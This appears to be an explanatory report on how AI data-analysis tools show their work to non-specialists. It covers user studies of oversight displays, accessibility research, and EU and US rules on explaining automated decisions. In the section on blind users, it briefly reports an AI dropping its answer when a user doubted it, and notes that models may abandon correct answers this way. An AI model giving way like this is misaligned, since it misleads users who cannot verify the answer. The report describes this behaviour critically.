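For the third study, the researchers put the requirements and assumptions next to the trace and linked each one to highlighted evidence. A green tick meant a requirement was met, a yellow question mark meant it was unknown and a red cross meant it was contradicted. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the original display and four with the new one. Half the answers were wrong.

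The researchers report the results as *Hedges' g*, which expresses a difference between two averages in units of the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual results vary:

g = J × (M_new − M_old) / s

M_new and M_old are the averages for the two displays, s is the standard deviation, and J, which is slightly less than 1, corrects for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

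When people correctly identified a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old one. The 41-second difference is about two-thirds of the 62-second standard deviation, or g = −0.65 after the correction.

Accuracy barely changed, rising from 72.9% with the old display to 77.1% with the new one (g = 0.18). Judging by the published averages, people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The small gain came from accepting two more right answers with the new display. But when people accepted a wrong answer, their confidence averaged 4.82 out of 7 with the new display, up from 3.64 with the old one (g = 0.85).

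With only 12 participants, these estimates are rough. The 95% confidence interval for the faster error finding runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so there may have been no real gain in speed. The interval for confidence in missed errors runs from 0.01 to 1.88, so the effect could be negligible or very large. Participants could also use the browser freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have reduced the measured difference between the displays.

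The green ticks in the new display may have contributed to the misplaced confidence, as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues acknowledge. They wrote the display by hand but based it on the agent's account. If the trace wrongly listed a requirement as met, the display showed a green tick beside that requirement.

A line such as "assumes you live outside Washington State" is presented as an assumption, not a fact, and a resident of the state can see at once that it is wrong. Three participants disagreed with some of the agent's assumptions and said they would have changed them. Two worried that a short or empty list meant something was missing. Since the new display combined ticks, assumptions and links, the study can't show what each contributed.

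### Approving steps during the work

By the time a user reads a finished trace, later steps may already depend on an early mistake. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) presents PISTA, an Excel agent that stops along the way. It first lists decisions the user may want to make, such as how to handle missing values. It then pauses whenever it changes data or formulas, or makes a choice that affects later steps.

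At each pause, PISTA shows its reason for the step, the formula and the cells involved. The user can ask a question, change only that step or try an alternative without losing the original version. The timing of the pauses was a compromise, because in an earlier trial with eight people, very small steps disrupted the work and large ones were hard to check.

Sixteen people, mostly graduate students with Excel experience, then did one financial task with PISTA and another with a baseline version that lacked these features. The baseline therefore made all its changes at once and summarised them.

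| Measure | PISTA | Baseline agent |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of the task completed | 53% | 50% |
| Problems detected per session | 2.12 | 1.75 |
| Points in people's explanations of the agent's work | 4.38 | 2.94 |
| Words per follow-up instruction | 12.9 | 27.6 |

People understood the work better with PISTA and could correct it with shorter instructions. Both differences were statistically significant. Twelve of the 16 participants also felt more ownership of the result. But people completed about as much of the task either way, and the count of problems they detected includes some that the tool pointed out.

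Sabouri and colleagues conclude that good oversight depends on users taking part while the agent works, not on better review afterwards. The experiment can't establish that, because the two agents differed in what they showed as well as when they showed it. A fairer test of timing would give a third group PISTA's steps and formulas after the work was finished.

Participants also trusted PISTA more because they could inspect each step. One said this made thorough checking feel less necessary, which is worrying because nearly half of the work was still incomplete or wrong.

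Pauses also make it harder for people to do something else while the agent works. Eight of the 12 people in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study wanted to do that, but an agent that waits for approval can't finish without them. Half of them wanted the agent to ask more clarifying questions, and two suggested combining the questions into a single interruption. PISTA comes close to that by listing decisions at the start, although some questions arise only after the agent has looked at the data.

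### Details on demand

*Progressive disclosure* means showing a short overview first and letting the user open more detail. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman summed up the idea for visual displays as "overview first, zoom and filter, then details-on-demand".

*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) presents a chatbot that answers questions about scientific papers and lets users compare its answers with the sources. A coloured bar shows how many of the papers' relevant claims the answer includes. Clicking on a claim in the answer brings up the matching claim and evidence from the paper. Red cards list relevant claims that the answer left out, whereas most displays give no sign of omissions.

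In one study, 26 scientists and engineers from NASA edited two AI-written drafts in about 20 minutes each, using PaperTrail for one and a chatbot with ordinary links to source passages for the other. They trusted the language model less with PaperTrail, rating their trust at 3.68 out of 7, compared with 4.22 with the chatbot.

Reliance didn't fall with it. Martin-Boyle and colleagues measured reliance by how much of the draft people left alone:

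reliance = 1 − (number of word edits) / (number of words in the longer version)

The average score was 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 without it, where 1 means the person changed nothing. The difference was not statistically significant. People also found PaperTrail harder to use. Some called it cluttered on a laptop, and answers to new questions took about 90 seconds to appear.

More than half of the participants mentioned time pressure, so they may have doubted the text but lacked the time to act on their doubts. PaperTrail made errors seem more likely, but checking for them still took a lot of effort.

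The measure of reliance has weaknesses too. It counts corrections and changes of style in the same way, and it doesn't measure whether the words people kept were right. PaperTrail also marked up the chatbot's answers rather than the draft, so people had to work out which of their doubts applied to the text they were editing.

Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest adapting the detail to the question, with simple links for simple questions and the full display for complicated ones. But details on demand help only users who think to ask for them. Only six of PISTA's 16 users used its display of formulas and cells. Four people in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study checked further only if something in the output looked unlikely, so an error that leaves the output looking plausible would give them no reason to check.

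### Making people think first

All these displays are meant to make checking easier. *Cognitive forcing* instead interrupts people to make it harder to accept an answer without thinking. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this with 199 people, who had to look at photographs of meals, identify the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and choose a replacement with a similar flavour.

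A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, sometimes with a note of its confidence. People in the cognitive forcing groups had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before they saw the suggestion.

| Choosing the ingredient to replace | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
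|---|---|---|---|
| Right choice, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right choice when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong choice | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance, and the three versions didn't differ significantly. But when the AI was wrong, people in these groups still did much worse than people who had no AI.

Overall accuracy was almost the same with and without cognitive forcing. Judging from the averages, people's accuracy fell from roughly 72% to 67% when the AI was right, which cancelled out most of the gain in accuracy when the AI was wrong. Forcing is therefore most useful where accepting a wrong answer is much worse than rejecting a right one.

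When the AI was wrong, people tended to do better with the designs they liked and trusted less. A company that chose its display by customer satisfaction might therefore drop the features that help people catch errors. The benefit of the less popular designs was also greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

Some of these methods are harder to use for data analysis. An office manager can't run a regression before seeing the tool's result, and a 30-second wait doesn't help someone who can't work out an answer alone. But the manager could decide how to count cancelled flights before seeing which airline comes out ahead. If the tool asked for that decision first, its answer couldn't influence the manager's judgement.

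### The cancelled flights in four designs

In the flight example, the same hidden choice could reach the manager in several ways.

| Design | How the manager could find the choice | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Review afterwards | The trace includes the step that averages the delay column | The step looks reasonable, or the manager never opens the trace |
| Approval during the work | The tool pauses before it calculates the averages | After several routine pauses, the manager approves this one without thinking |
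| List of assumptions | A line under the answer reads "cancelled flights count as 0 minutes late" | The tool doesn't recognise the assumption and leaves it out |
| Details on demand | Clicking on Carrier A's average opens its ten flights | Nothing about the answer makes the manager want to click |

The list of assumptions takes the manager the least effort to check, because it can be read in a few seconds and the manager doesn't have to suspect a mistake first. The studies give it some support, although none of them tested such a list on its own.

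A tool could combine the list of choices with approval by repeating the analysis under each plausible alternative. If leaving out the cancelled flights reversed the ranking, as it does here, the tool would pause and ask the manager to approve that choice. If rounding the delays differently didn't change the result, that choice could stay in the list. The tool would then interrupt the manager only for choices that affect the decision, and the extra computing would usually cost far less than the manager's time.

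If the tool did not detect that the zeros stood for cancelled flights, the manager's best chance of catching the error would be to open the ten rows and wonder why two flights had no delay when the rest averaged 20 minutes.

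## Which non-specialists can use the transparency on offer?

A blind office manager who opened the data for the ten flights behind Carrier A's average would hear it one cell at a time through a *screen reader*, software that reads a display aloud. The manager would have to remember the other eight delays to notice that the two zeros are unusual, while a sighted manager might spot them at a glance.

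When people call a tool inclusive, they may mean that more people can operate it, understand what it shows, or act on a problem they find. The argument for Talk2Data's speech interface, for example, is mostly that it lets more people operate the tool. Someone who can ask a question aloud may still be unable to judge or correct the answer.

### What users say they lack

*Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build AI products and 56 who work on AI policy. Only 28% of the users said current transparency practices reflect their needs very well, compared with 53% of builders and 49% of policymakers.

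Respondents rated the importance of 13 features, such as source citations and independent audits, and said whether an AI tool they used offered each one. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 100 and subtracted the percentage who said the feature was available:

gap = importance − availability

| | Users | Builders | Policymakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average importance of the 13 features | 82 | 84 | 83 |
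| Average availability | 47% | 65% | 60% |
| Gap for confidence estimates | 55 | 29 | 30 |
| Knew of or had used system cards | 29% | 73% | 68% |

All three groups valued transparency about equally, but users thought they were getting much less of it. In every group, some of the largest gaps were for confidence estimates and for information about training data and *system prompts*, the standing instructions a developer gives a model.

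The size of a gap is hard to interpret because it is a rating minus a percentage of people. Comparing the groups is safer, but the survey measured only what people believed was available. For example, 80% of builders and 66% of users said their tool provided privacy information. Some users may not have known where to look, and builders may use developer versions that show more.

*System cards* are documents in which a company describes how it built and tested an AI system. Users who knew of them rated their usefulness at 69 out of 100, compared with 80 among builders. The office manager couldn't learn from even a perfect system card how one particular file records cancelled flights.

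People may also want features that wouldn't help them much. In earlier experiments on automation, displaying a system's confidence didn't help people use its advice better. Preferences also change with the task. When Smith and colleagues asked users to imagine a factual question about the magnetic north pole, 12% put a statement of the tool's limits among their three most useful features, compared with 44% for a question about a persistent headache.

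All the respondents spoke English, and about two-thirds lived in the United States or South Africa. Only 12 came from countries in the survey's lowest income group, which excluded upper-middle-income countries such as South Africa. Their average gap was 34 points, compared with 30 for respondents in high-income countries, but 12 people are too few to show a real difference.

### Visual steps or a chatbot

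*Understanding the Effects of GenAI as No-Code Alternative* (Strobel, 2026) compared two ways of doing machine learning without writing code, in a Singapore Polytechnic course open to students of any subject. The tools were KNIME, a program in which users assemble an analysis on screen from ready-made steps, and a chatbot that wrote Python for students to run. Everyone used KNIME for one session and then chose a tool for the rest of the course.

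Of the 30 students who answered a survey, 20 mainly used KNIME and nine mainly used the chatbot. No student without coding experience chose the chatbot, but there were few such students because most of the class studied computing or electrical engineering. Some of those without experience gave practical reasons, such as having missed the first lesson, but they also saw KNIME as the safer option.

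KNIME gave students a fixed path and a visual interface, which 70% of its users cited as a reason for choosing it. But students spent much of the practice time finding the right window or button. Chatbot users valued speed (89%) and the ability to ask follow-up questions (56%), though some said parts of the exercises felt like "just copy-pasting" and wanted more explanation of the methods.

The two groups rated their tools almost equally for helping them understand the workflow, with 3.79 out of 5 for KNIME and 3.78 for the chatbot. KNIME users gained more confidence, but they had started with less.

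In earlier years, when the whole class used KNIME, Strobel could fix the software version and random settings so that students got comparable results. The chatbot's results varied, so a student whose answer differed from a neighbour's couldn't assume that either was wrong.

Students chose their own tool, so these differences may come from the students rather than the tools. Chatbot users already had much more experience generating code with AI. The study also relied on students' own reports and didn't measure whether they could find mistakes.

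In the first week, students also had to install Python software on their laptops to run the chatbot's code, and few got the demonstration working. Many products have since removed this obstacle. ChatGPT's data analysis feature, for example, runs the code itself, so a beginner might find it much easier than these students did. Strobel recommends starting with KNIME and then offering the chatbot with an online service that runs the code.

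### Checking an analysis by ear

A chat window is mostly text, but it still needs work before a blind person can use it comfortably. *Touching or Chatting* (2026) presents a chat website tested and revised with a blind co-author. The site announces when the AI is working and reads new answers aloud as they arrive. Users can jump between messages by heading, and a spoken label identifies who wrote each one.

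Explanations are often harder to make accessible, because many of them are charts or coloured maps. *Who Benefits from AI Explanations?* (Peixoto, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 79 studies that tested AI explanations with users, and only one included participants who reported a visual impairment. Research on AI explanations seldom tests them with users at all, according to *The Perceptual Gap* (2026).

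Peixoto and colleagues asked three people with sight loss to try a traffic-forecasting tool. Its explanations described how much inputs such as vehicle speed influenced each forecast. All three said the simplified explanations gave them a better overall understanding than the detailed ones, although they favoured a detailed version when they needed depth. They preferred paragraphs or short points to complex charts, and found tables hard to picture even when the screen reader announced the row headers.

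Three people can't represent everyone with sight loss, but their trouble with tables matters because a table is one of the few ways someone who can't read code can check an analysis. A blind manager might do better with a spoken sentence such as "two of Carrier A's ten flights have a delay of exactly zero".

Sakib, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed six screen-reader users for *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users*, mostly about tools that describe photographs. The participants preferred explanations they could question. One described asking whether a shirt was really red, after which the AI apologised and changed its answer to maroon. This person could challenge the answer but couldn't tell from the conversation which answer was right, because a model may change a correct answer when someone doubts it.

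The participants also tended to blame themselves for the AI's mistakes, assuming that they had taken a bad photograph. Someone analysing data could similarly assume that they had worded a question badly, and rephrase it several times without suspecting the tool.

They had practical ways to check the AI's answers. One scanned a can's barcode and compared it with the AI's description. Another took three or four photographs from different angles and trusted an answer that came up three times. People in *Say It My Way* (2026) compared several AI tools, and for high-stakes material such as medication labels they wanted either this comparison or confirmation from a sighted person. In *More Than Just Access* (2026), a participant who knew the subject caught a wrong measurement that the system had not flagged.

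Repeating a question helps only if the errors are independent. If a tool misidentified one object in ten at random, it would be wrong three times in a row for only one object in 1,000. But a file that records cancelled flights as zeros could cause a data tool to make the same error every time. The barcode is a better check because it comes from a separate source. The equivalent for the flight data would be the airline's own count of completed flights.

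Sakib and colleagues argue that agents make these problems worse, because a sighted user can watch an agent and interrupt it, while a blind user has no equivalent way to monitor it. They want agents to ask for confirmation before any step that can't be undone.

### Shorter explanations and different ways of thinking

People who struggle with numbers or know little about AI may also prefer less detail. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) warns that technical charts can overload people without statistical training, and recommends progressive disclosure. But it reports that some users felt more confident after a "short and confident explanation" without fully understanding the system. A simpler explanation can therefore make people comfortable without making them better at finding mistakes.

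No single style of explanation seems to suit everyone. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (Ahn and Alikhani, 2025) compared six explanations that differed in how much information they selected and how they contrasted the result with alternatives. Contrastive explanations, which might say why a bank refused a loan instead of granting it, weren't generally the easiest to understand or the most popular, though researchers often recommend them. People's preferences varied with who they were and what the explanation was about.

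GenderMag, a method for designing software for varied users, covers five aspects of how people solve problems: their motivation for using technology, their confidence with computers, their attitude to risk, how much information they gather before acting, and whether they learn by following a process or by tinkering. Women and men differ on average in these styles, but designers using the method consider the styles rather than gender. *"Over-the-Hood" AI Inclusivity Bugs* (2025) uses the term "inclusivity bug" for a product's failure to serve people at one end of the range for any of these styles.

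Hamid, Moussaoui and colleagues (2024), in *Inclusive Design of AI's Explanations*, tested such repairs with 69 people who had never taken an AI course. The participants watched two AI players compete at a modified version of tic-tac-toe and tried to predict one player's moves. About half saw the original explanations, and the rest saw a version that a product team had revised with GenderMag. The revised version included the exact chances of winning and a list of the AI's five best options on its previous move.

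The revised version improved people's understanding of how the AI chose its moves. Participants whose styles the original had served badly averaged 141, compared with 113 for similar people who saw the original. The difference between women and men also shrank by 45%.

But the revision didn't help people predict what the AI would do next. Their average error was slightly higher, at 0.126 instead of 0.113, though the difference could be due to chance. Hamid and colleagues suspect the list of five moves was the problem, because it described the previous turn and was sometimes out of date once the opponent had moved. On one of the 17 turns, only 8 of the 35 people with the list chose the right square, compared with 20 of the 34 without it. A more inclusive explanation can teach people how a system works and still lead them to the wrong decision.

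Other designs also benefit people unevenly. Cognitive forcing, for instance, was most helpful to people who enjoy effortful thinking. Programmers differ too, and *No Two Developers Think Alike* (2026) cites research that found inequities across all five GenderMag styles in how people received AI explanations of code.

### Languages, cultures and designers' guesses

People who don't speak English well might gain a lot from asking questions in their own words. *From keywords to semantics* (Halstead, Green and colleagues, 2025) reports on focus groups with 27 people who use research data, including students, academics and local-government analysts. The participants expected conversational search to open up data to non-specialists and non-native English speakers, because users wouldn't have to guess the keywords in a dataset's description. They also wanted users to have training and a way to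 check what the AI found. The study didn't test such a tool.

Studies of AI tools often exclude people with limited English. Smith and colleagues required participants to speak English, as did Sakib and colleagues. Lee and colleagues, who watched beginners make charts with ChatGPT, excluded five of their 25 recruits because of technical problems or insufficient English. These studies may therefore underestimate the difficulties of people working in a second language.

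Research on AI explanations also covers a narrow range of cultures. *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research* (2024) examined more than 200 user studies and found that most relied on Western participants and many generalised their results to people they hadn't tested. It argues from psychological studies that popular types of explanation probably suit people from individualist cultures better, though this has not yet been shown for data analysis. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) notes that direct cross-cultural studies of people's preferences are still scarce.

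Culture may also affect how people respond to a chatbot's manner. According to *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), compared with people in the United States, Germany or Japan, those in countries including Indonesia, Nigeria and Brazil saw an AI as more humanlike. Making the AI more humanlike didn't reliably increase trust, and Japanese participants responded negatively. A friendly conversational style might therefore encourage overreliance in one country and put people off in another.

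Some of the available evidence on *neurodivergent* people, such as those with autism or ADHD, is about designers instead of users. In interviews reported in *I Hadn't Thought About That* (2025), creators of humanlike AI guessed at what neurodivergent users would need. One left out humour in case users misread it, and another proposed "extra persuasive intervention tools" for people who supposedly lacked motivation. None of those quoted had studied neurodivergent users' needs. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025), which appears to describe the same interviews, adds that designers often removed a feature instead of adapting it.

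### What builders would show

Builders also have views on what non-technical users should see. The 13 people interviewed for *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, all of whom had built systems of several cooperating agents at one large technology company, wanted to keep the most detailed records for developers. For users, they suggested four main things:

- a clear statement of what the system can't do
- a short summary of its purpose and results
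- evidence that it works
- a picture of how the agents pass work to each other, such as a group chat or flow diagram

One builder thought it was too early to design transparency for users. Another described the catch-22 in the title: transparency is essential for long-term trust, but people may not ask for it until someone has convinced them the system works.

A statement of limits is the best supported of the builders' suggestions, since users in Smith and colleagues' survey also wanted one when the stakes were high. But 72% of users put sources among their three most useful features for the simple factual question, and sources weren't prominent in the builders' suggestions. A diagram is riskier because it may exclude people who can't see it, and people who checked an agent's work with a flowchart missed most of its wrong answers.

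### Is an unrestricted chatbot more inclusive?

With a chatbot that accepts any request, a beginner doesn't have to learn an interface like KNIME's or understand a list of permitted operations. Restrictions may also hurt non-specialists most, because a programmer who reaches a tool's limits can write the missing step, while an office manager has to ask a colleague for help or give up.

Lee and colleagues found that beginners could operate ChatGPT easily and were fairly satisfied with it (3.93 out of 5). Yet 26 of their 60 sessions contained a chart that was hard or impossible to use, a false conclusion, or both. ChatGPT identified a problem in only eight of the 32 requests the researchers judged flawed or ambiguous.

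Even when participants noticed a problem, they often couldn't fix it. They failed in 11 of 16 attempts to tidy a cluttered chart. One said that a small adjustment "completely wrecked the entire chart". Newer models would probably handle more of these requests, but users still have to recognise that something needs fixing. Because participants used a chatbot instead of learning a charting program, they had to judge the charts without the knowledge they might have gained from learning one.

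A tool can also be easy to converse with without being unrestricted. Talk2Data is conversational despite its sandbox, and a designer could build a similar interface for a small set of tested operations. The advantage of an unrestricted tool is that it can attempt a wider range of tasks. That makes it the more inclusive choice when users can easily judge the result, as with a column of reformatted dates.

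For an average or a forecast, a conversational tool with tested operations would probably serve more people if it stated its assumptions in ordinary words. A screen reader can read out "cancelled flights count as 0 minutes late" in a few seconds, and a manager can object to it without knowing any statistics or finding a button. A manager who speaks little English would need a translation of that line that preserves the difference between a cancelled flight and a delayed one.

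## What does the law require a tool to show its users?

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose. Most of its requirements to show how a system works apply only to *high-risk* systems, such as those that score loan applicants. The Act does not require a tool to tell the office manager that an average counts two cancelled flights as 0 minutes late.

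The Act calls the company that develops a system the *provider* and the organisation that uses it for its work the *deployer*. The manager is neither. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, employees who use a tool under their employer's control aren't separate deployers. Information that the law guarantees to the deployer may therefore never reach the employee who reads the tool's answers.

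### Four duties with different recipients

| Duty | Who owes it to whom | Where it is | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | The provider, to people who interact with the system | AI Act, Article 50 | In application |
| Giving instructions for use | The provider of a high-risk system, to the deployer | AI Act, Article 13 | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
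| Enabling human oversight | The provider and deployer, to the people who oversee a high-risk system | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Postponed to the same dates |
| Explaining a decision | The organisation responsible, to the person affected | AI Act, Article 86, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | GDPR in application, Article 86 unclear |

Under Article 50, providers must ensure that people are told from the start of their first interaction that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The Commission expects the notice to help people calibrate their trust, but it can do so only roughly, because people who know that an AI wrote an answer still don't know whether it is wrong. Providers must also put a machine-readable mark on the text, images, audio and video that their systems generate.

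Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to come with instructions that let the deployer interpret the output and use it appropriately. They must cover the system's purpose, its accuracy and the known circumstances in which it could cause harm. A lender using such a system to assess loan applicants would receive these instructions, but the applicants would not.

*Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires the system's design to enable the people who oversee it to understand its capacities and limits, detect anomalies, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. Article 26, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence.

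### The postponed rules

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect a week earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit assessment, as the National Law Review notes in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028.

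One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Their first standard for the Act, published in October 2026, covers quality management, so developers still have no official standard for effective human oversight.

Some systems may remain exempt for much longer. The rules will cover a high-risk system sold before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. The exemption also applies to new copies of the same type and model, so a lender could buy a scoring tool in 2029 that is exempt from Articles 13 and 14 because another lender bought the same tool in 2027. The exemption may be less useful for tools built on language models, because replacing the language model could well count as a significant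 change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

The amendment also weakened a duty that covers ordinary tools. From February 2025, providers and deployers had to take measures to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Now they have to support staff in developing that knowledge, but don't have to guarantee any particular level. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* says it is not yet clear how this will work in practice.

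It is harder to determine whether Article 86 has any practical effect yet. *Article 86*, in the same Commission edition, gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the main elements of a decision that significantly affects them. The amendment didn't postpone it, so it formally began to apply on 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and the rules for classifying those systems don't apply until December 2027. A lender could argue that the right has no practical effect until then, and an applicant could argue that the list in Annex III is already clear enough.

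### What a useful explanation contains

An applicant may not need Article 86. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

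In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU considered what people should be told about an automated assessment. A mobile phone company had refused a woman, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment found her credit insufficient. Dun & Bradstreet, which produced the assessment, told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting" and claimed that trade secrecy protected the rest.

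An Austrian court ruled that this wasn't enough, but the city authority enforcing the ruling decided that the company had already complied. CK went to court again, and an expert appointed by the court recommended disclosing her data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the information.

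The CJEU instead held that CK was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that she could understand which of her data the company had used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough by itself, because neither is concise and intelligible. But the complexity of the calculation doesn't excuse a company from explaining it. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far the result would have changed if her personal data had been different.

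A hypothetical lender awards points for income, years at the current address and payment history, and requires at least 60 in total. An applicant gets 30 points for income, 5 for one year at the address and 15 for payment history, for a total of 50. Four years at the address would have earned 20 points instead of 5, bringing the total to 65. The lender could write, "You would have been accepted if you had lived at your address for four years instead of one."

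An applicant who has lived there for six years would see immediately that the lender has the wrong data. Like the line about the cancelled flights, this explanation gives the reader a fact they can check. But it wouldn't show that the lender had given too much weight to addresses, because the applicant can't see how well the score predicts other people's repayments.

The words "actually applied" also matter. According to the Austrian court, the information CK received suggested that her credit was good, although the assessment behind the refusal had found the opposite. The CJEU held that the company had to explain the difference. In AI terminology, the law requires a faithful explanation. A lender that asked a language model to write a plausible reason after each refusal would meet this requirement only if the reason matched the calculation.

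### Who decides what stays secret?

Companies often defend opacity as a way to protect trade secrets. The CJEU accepted that the right to an explanation has to be weighed against such interests. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (CJEU, 2025), a company that considers some of the information secret has to give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the applicant may see. The same procedure applies to other people's personal data, such as the list of scores that the Austrian expert wanted.

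Austrian law had generally denied people access to information if disclosure would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR doesn't allow such a general exclusion. A trade secret can therefore limit what an explanation includes, but it isn't automatically a reason to withhold the explanation altogether.

### The American rule on refusing credit

The United States has had a narrower duty since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, lenders have to give the specific reasons for refusing credit, or tell applicants they can ask for them. The duty applies whether a person or an algorithm made the decision, so applicants don't have to show that it was fully automated.

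Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that denies credit can't just tell the applicant "you failed to reach the required score." If the lender used a scoring system, the reasons it gives must be factors that the system actually scored. According to the official commentary, listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant, and the lender needn't explain how or why a factor counted against them.

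In the invented example, "length of residence" would therefore be an acceptable reason in the United States. The applicant would learn which factor mattered, but not that the lender had recorded one year or that four would have been enough. An applicant who had lived at the address for six years might suspect a mistake, but would have to ask more questions to find it.

The Act itself requires lenders to give specific reasons, so the duty doesn't depend on guidance from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the agency that writes Regulation B. In November 2025 the Bureau proposed changes to the regulation's rules on discrimination claims, lenders who discourage applications and special credit programmes, but not to the notice of reasons.

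### The flight assistant and the loan scorer

Suppose both tools are in use in the EU. The flight assistant's provider has to make clear that the assistant is an AI system, but this is probably obvious if the product calls itself an AI assistant. The provider may also have to mark a written summary as AI-generated, though the Commission describes a narrow exemption for some business uses. Short sequences of numbers and source code need no mark, so the figure "16 minutes" and the line of Python behind it are both exempt. A mark on the summary would show only that an AI wrote it.

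The manager's employer has to support the staff's knowledge of AI. Articles 13, 14 and 86 of the AI Act don't apply, because comparing airlines isn't a high-risk use. The GDPR's right to an explanation doesn't apply either, because the averages don't involve a decision about a person. An airline that lost a contract because of the wrong average couldn't use Article 86 or the GDPR to demand an explanation.

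The answer could change if the manager used the tool differently. If a public body published the written comparison to inform travellers, it might have to label the text as AI-generated unless someone had reviewed it and taken editorial responsibility. The Commission defines human review as someone with relevant knowledge examining the substance, so correcting the spelling doesn't count. A tool intended to evaluate individual employees by the delays on their flights would probably be high-risk, even if it did the same arithmetic, because Annex III covers monitoring and evaluating workers.

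The loan scorer is subject to far more duties. The GDPR already entitles an applicant to an explanation if the lender refuses the loan automatically or relies heavily on the score. From December 2027, unless the tool is exempt because of its age, the AI Act will also require the provider to supply instructions and design the tool for human oversight, and the lender to assign competent people to oversee it. The Act's right to an explanation, in Article 86, also covers decisions in which a loan officer uses the score but makes the final choice, so it could help applicants whom the GDPR's right doesn't cover.

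### Does the law require restrictions or displayed code?

These rules make an unrestricted pipeline hard to use for loans, though none of them requires a constrained one. If a tool wrote a new program for each applicant, the provider would struggle to state its accuracy in the instructions. The lender would also find it hard to tell an applicant how a longer residence would have changed the result, because a second run might use a different program. The lender could solve the second problem by saving each program and rerunning it with one value changed, but a fixed scoring method would be simpler.

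None of the rules requires the tool to display code either. After *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a lender that sent a refused applicant hundreds of lines of Python would not meet its duty to explain the decision. An authority or court may still need the code to check whether the explanation is accurate. High-risk systems will also have to log events automatically, but the AI Act gives the applicant no general right to read the logs. The law therefore distinguishes the explanation an applicant can read from the records an authority or court can inspect.

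### Will the overseers notice?

Article 14 of the EU AI Act depends on people noticing when a high-risk system goes wrong. It requires these systems to be designed so that overseers can "remain aware" of their possible tendency to over-rely on the system, which it calls automation bias. But Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions don't prevent this bias, so a loan officer could know about it and still approve a wrong score.

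The working conditions may make this more likely. A loan officer who reviews many applications, most of them scored sensibly, is in a similar position to the operators who missed a reliable system's failures when monitoring it was only one of their tasks. A score that is ten points too low doesn't look unusual. Lenders also eventually learn which borrowers failed to repay, but never whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

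The Act requires more than awareness when a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other biometric data. At least two competent people must verify the match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. The second check adds little if both people start from the system's answer and are convinced by the same resemblance.

Article 14 doesn't expressly require anyone to measure how many errors the overseers catch. A lender could measure this by adding applications with known scoring errors to the officers' normal work and counting how many they correct.
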